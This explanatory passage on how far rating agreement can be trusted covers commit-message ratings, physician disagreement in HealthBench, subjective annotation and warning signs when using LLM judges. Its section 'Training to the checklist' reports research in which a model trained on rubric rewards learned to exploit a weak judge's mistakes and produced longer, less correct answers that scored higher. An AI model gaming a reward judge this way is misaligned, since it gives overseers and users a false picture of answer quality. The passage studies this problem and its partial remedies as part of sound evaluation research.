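A single agreement figure also mixes items that everyone finds easy with items that divide the raters. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of item in three sets of software engineering ratings. One set contained 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. All the agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

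| Messages | Share | Between raters | GPT-4 with the raters' median | One rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| All six scores equal | 21% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scores up to one point apart | 29% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Scores further apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

At least two raters were two or more points apart on half of the messages, even though the overall alpha of 0.69 looks respectable. Alpha was bound to be lower for those messages, since He and colleagues grouped the messages by how much raters disagreed. But the share of messages with such large disagreements is informative, and readers can't work it out from the overall alpha.

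On the disputed messages, GPT-4 scores 0.63 against the median of six people, and a single rater scores 0.57 against the median of the other five, a difference that could be chance. Comparing people with each other one by one gives only 0.40, but that isn't a fair comparison for GPT-4's score, because taking a median smooths out individual quirks.

Sorting items by how much the raters disagree causes a second distortion. The raters disagree on the disputed items by definition, while the judge's ratings played no part in the sorting. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by 0.43 at judging whether a summary covered the content. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and sorted the items by the other raters' disagreement, that person appeared to beat the others by a similar margin, 0.48 for one programming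 language and 0.39 for another.

### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench

HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria are much narrower than "Is this a good answer?", but physicians still often disagree about whether an answer meets them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Since 77 per cent of verdicts were "met", two people guessing "met" at that rate would disagree on about 35 per cent. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36, slightly below Anna and Ben's on family status.

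Little of the disagreement came from a few harsh physicians or a few bad criteria. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the seven most unusual physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Criteria with more evaluative wording caused only very slightly more disagreement.

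Missing information mattered more. Another group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Lacks context or is ambiguously worded | 28.0% |
| Raises a question on which medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Neither | 13.2% |

If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's age, one physician may assume a toddler and another a teenager. The designer can add the age to the conversation or let physicians answer "cannot tell".

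These labels still explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. No physician rated the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest is carelessness and how much is a lasting difference of opinion. The paper also reports that 82 per cent of the variation in verdicts lies in individual cases. That figure includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone.

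### When disagreement is worth keeping

If a survey asks people which posts they find hateful, the differences between their answers are findings rather than errors. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive rating projects, which record what each rater believes, from prescriptive ones, in which all raters apply one belief that the designer sets out in guidelines.

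One study randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and had a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a one- or two-sentence definition. Their kappa was 0.15, so the short definition did not improve agreement over asking for personal feelings.

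As with the review teams that wrote their own rules for judging trials, another company could write different guidelines, also get a kappa of 0.78, and remove different posts.

Descriptive projects have their own difficulties. Estimating how many people in a population find a post hateful takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from that population. Researchers also struggle to distinguish a sincere minority view from a mistake. If they then reduce the answers to a majority verdict, they discard the differences in opinion they set out to record.

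A rater may also think more than one answer is defensible. Suppose 40 of 100 raters think a comment is toxic, 30 think it isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable, depending on whether "toxic" includes sarcasm. If everyone has to choose and the last 30 all say no, 40 per cent of the answers are yes. If they all say yes, 70 per cent are. The majority verdict therefore depends on how those 30 raters choose between two answers they consider reasonable.

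*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how making raters pick one answer affects the choice of an LLM judge, using 11 rating tasks and eight models. When several answers are reasonable, people and models may pick different ones, so a judge can look worse than it is. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked seventh of the eight when each rating had to be a single answer, but first when the comparison allowed for every answer a rater would consider reasonable. In that second comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had ranked first on single answers, was 30 per cent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

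Adding the answer "Either is reasonable", with instructions on when to choose it, keeps a record of which cases are disputed. It differs from "cannot tell", which means that evidence is missing. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide what to do with the disputed cases. A site for children might remove such comments, while a political forum might leave them up.

### When everyone needs one standard

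Many ratings have to lead to a decision, and people reasonably expect the same decision in similar cases. If two tenants have the same broken boiler, one should not get a repair grant and the other a refusal because they met different inspectors. A written standard also gives a tenant something specific to challenge. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that guidelines let other people see and challenge the chosen belief. They also warn that those who choose it can disregard minority views if the people who hold those views have no part in the choice.

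A designer can choose between the two kinds of project by considering what should happen when two careful raters disagree. If someone would have to overrule one of them, the project needs a shared standard, and the disagreement is a reason to improve the guidelines. If both views would belong in the report, the raters should keep their own definitions. Designers who don't choose tend to end up with ratings that neither represent people's opinions nor follow a consistent rule.

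Raters can often share definitions of the parts and still reach their own overall verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that when two LLM judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86 per cent of their judgements about separate qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, although they largely agreed about each plan's qualities. They may have weighted those qualities differently. A fixed rule for combining the ratings would have produced a unanimous winner, but only by setting the same weights for everyone. A website that compares workout plans could instead publish the separate ratings and let a beginner and an athlete each decide what matters.

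### Training to the checklist

People marked against a checklist have a reason to satisfy its items and neglect everything else. A medical student who knows that examiners tick off each question asked can learn to ask them all, whatever the patient says.

AI developers create the same incentive when they train models with rubric rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, an LLM judge scores each one against a list of criteria, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on 12,519 medical prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked its answers, without influencing the training.

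With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65 per cent. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Across all the training runs, a third of these mistakes involved a criterion that required two things when the answer supplied only one, which is another reason to ask about one thing at a time.

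The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric itself was incomplete. When the checkers used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
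|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to criteria for what an answer should include, and only 9 per cent to criteria for errors and other things it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria for what to include that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of criteria for what to avoid that they met fell slightly. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts a good answer includes.

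The verdicts without the rubric came from LLMs answering vague judgement questions, so they are not a perfect standard either. A long answer may also have received lower marks for relevance and correctness because of its length. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting and did not test whether adding more negative criteria would help.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. To counter this, they ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no particular criterion was sure to earn a reward. Ignoring about half of them raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1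 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions.

The remedy slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Both judges also scored against rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the model got worse at something no criterion covered.

### Warning signs

High raw agreement can be a warning sign when nearly every answer is the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases in which judges labelled almost everything "safe", so they mostly gave the same verdict but alpha was close to zero or negative.

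It can also be a warning sign if the only evidence for a new rater is that it agrees with the existing ones. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) found that on 91 of 103 criteria for grading students' work, the best LLM setup could replace one human rater without lowering agreement. An LLM that made the same mistakes as the human raters would also pass that test.

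| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| Agreement rose after a change of wording, and nobody measured anything else | Experts who have not seen the new wording rate a sample overall, and the designer compares both versions with their ratings |
| Nearly every answer is the same | Add cases that should get the other answer, and report alpha |
| Raters conferred or saw each other's scores | New raters apply the written instructions independently |
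| All the human ratings come from one kind of person | A second group, such as customers instead of staff, rates the same items |
| A new rater's only qualification is agreeing with the old ones | Both rate cases with a known answer, including spoiled ones |
| One figure covers all items | Report how many items divided the raters, and compare the judge with one person held out from the group |
| Scores rose after people or models learned the criteria | Raters without the checklist compare work from before and after, not knowing which is which |
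| Longer work scores higher | Add true but useless sentences to some answers and see whether their scores rise |
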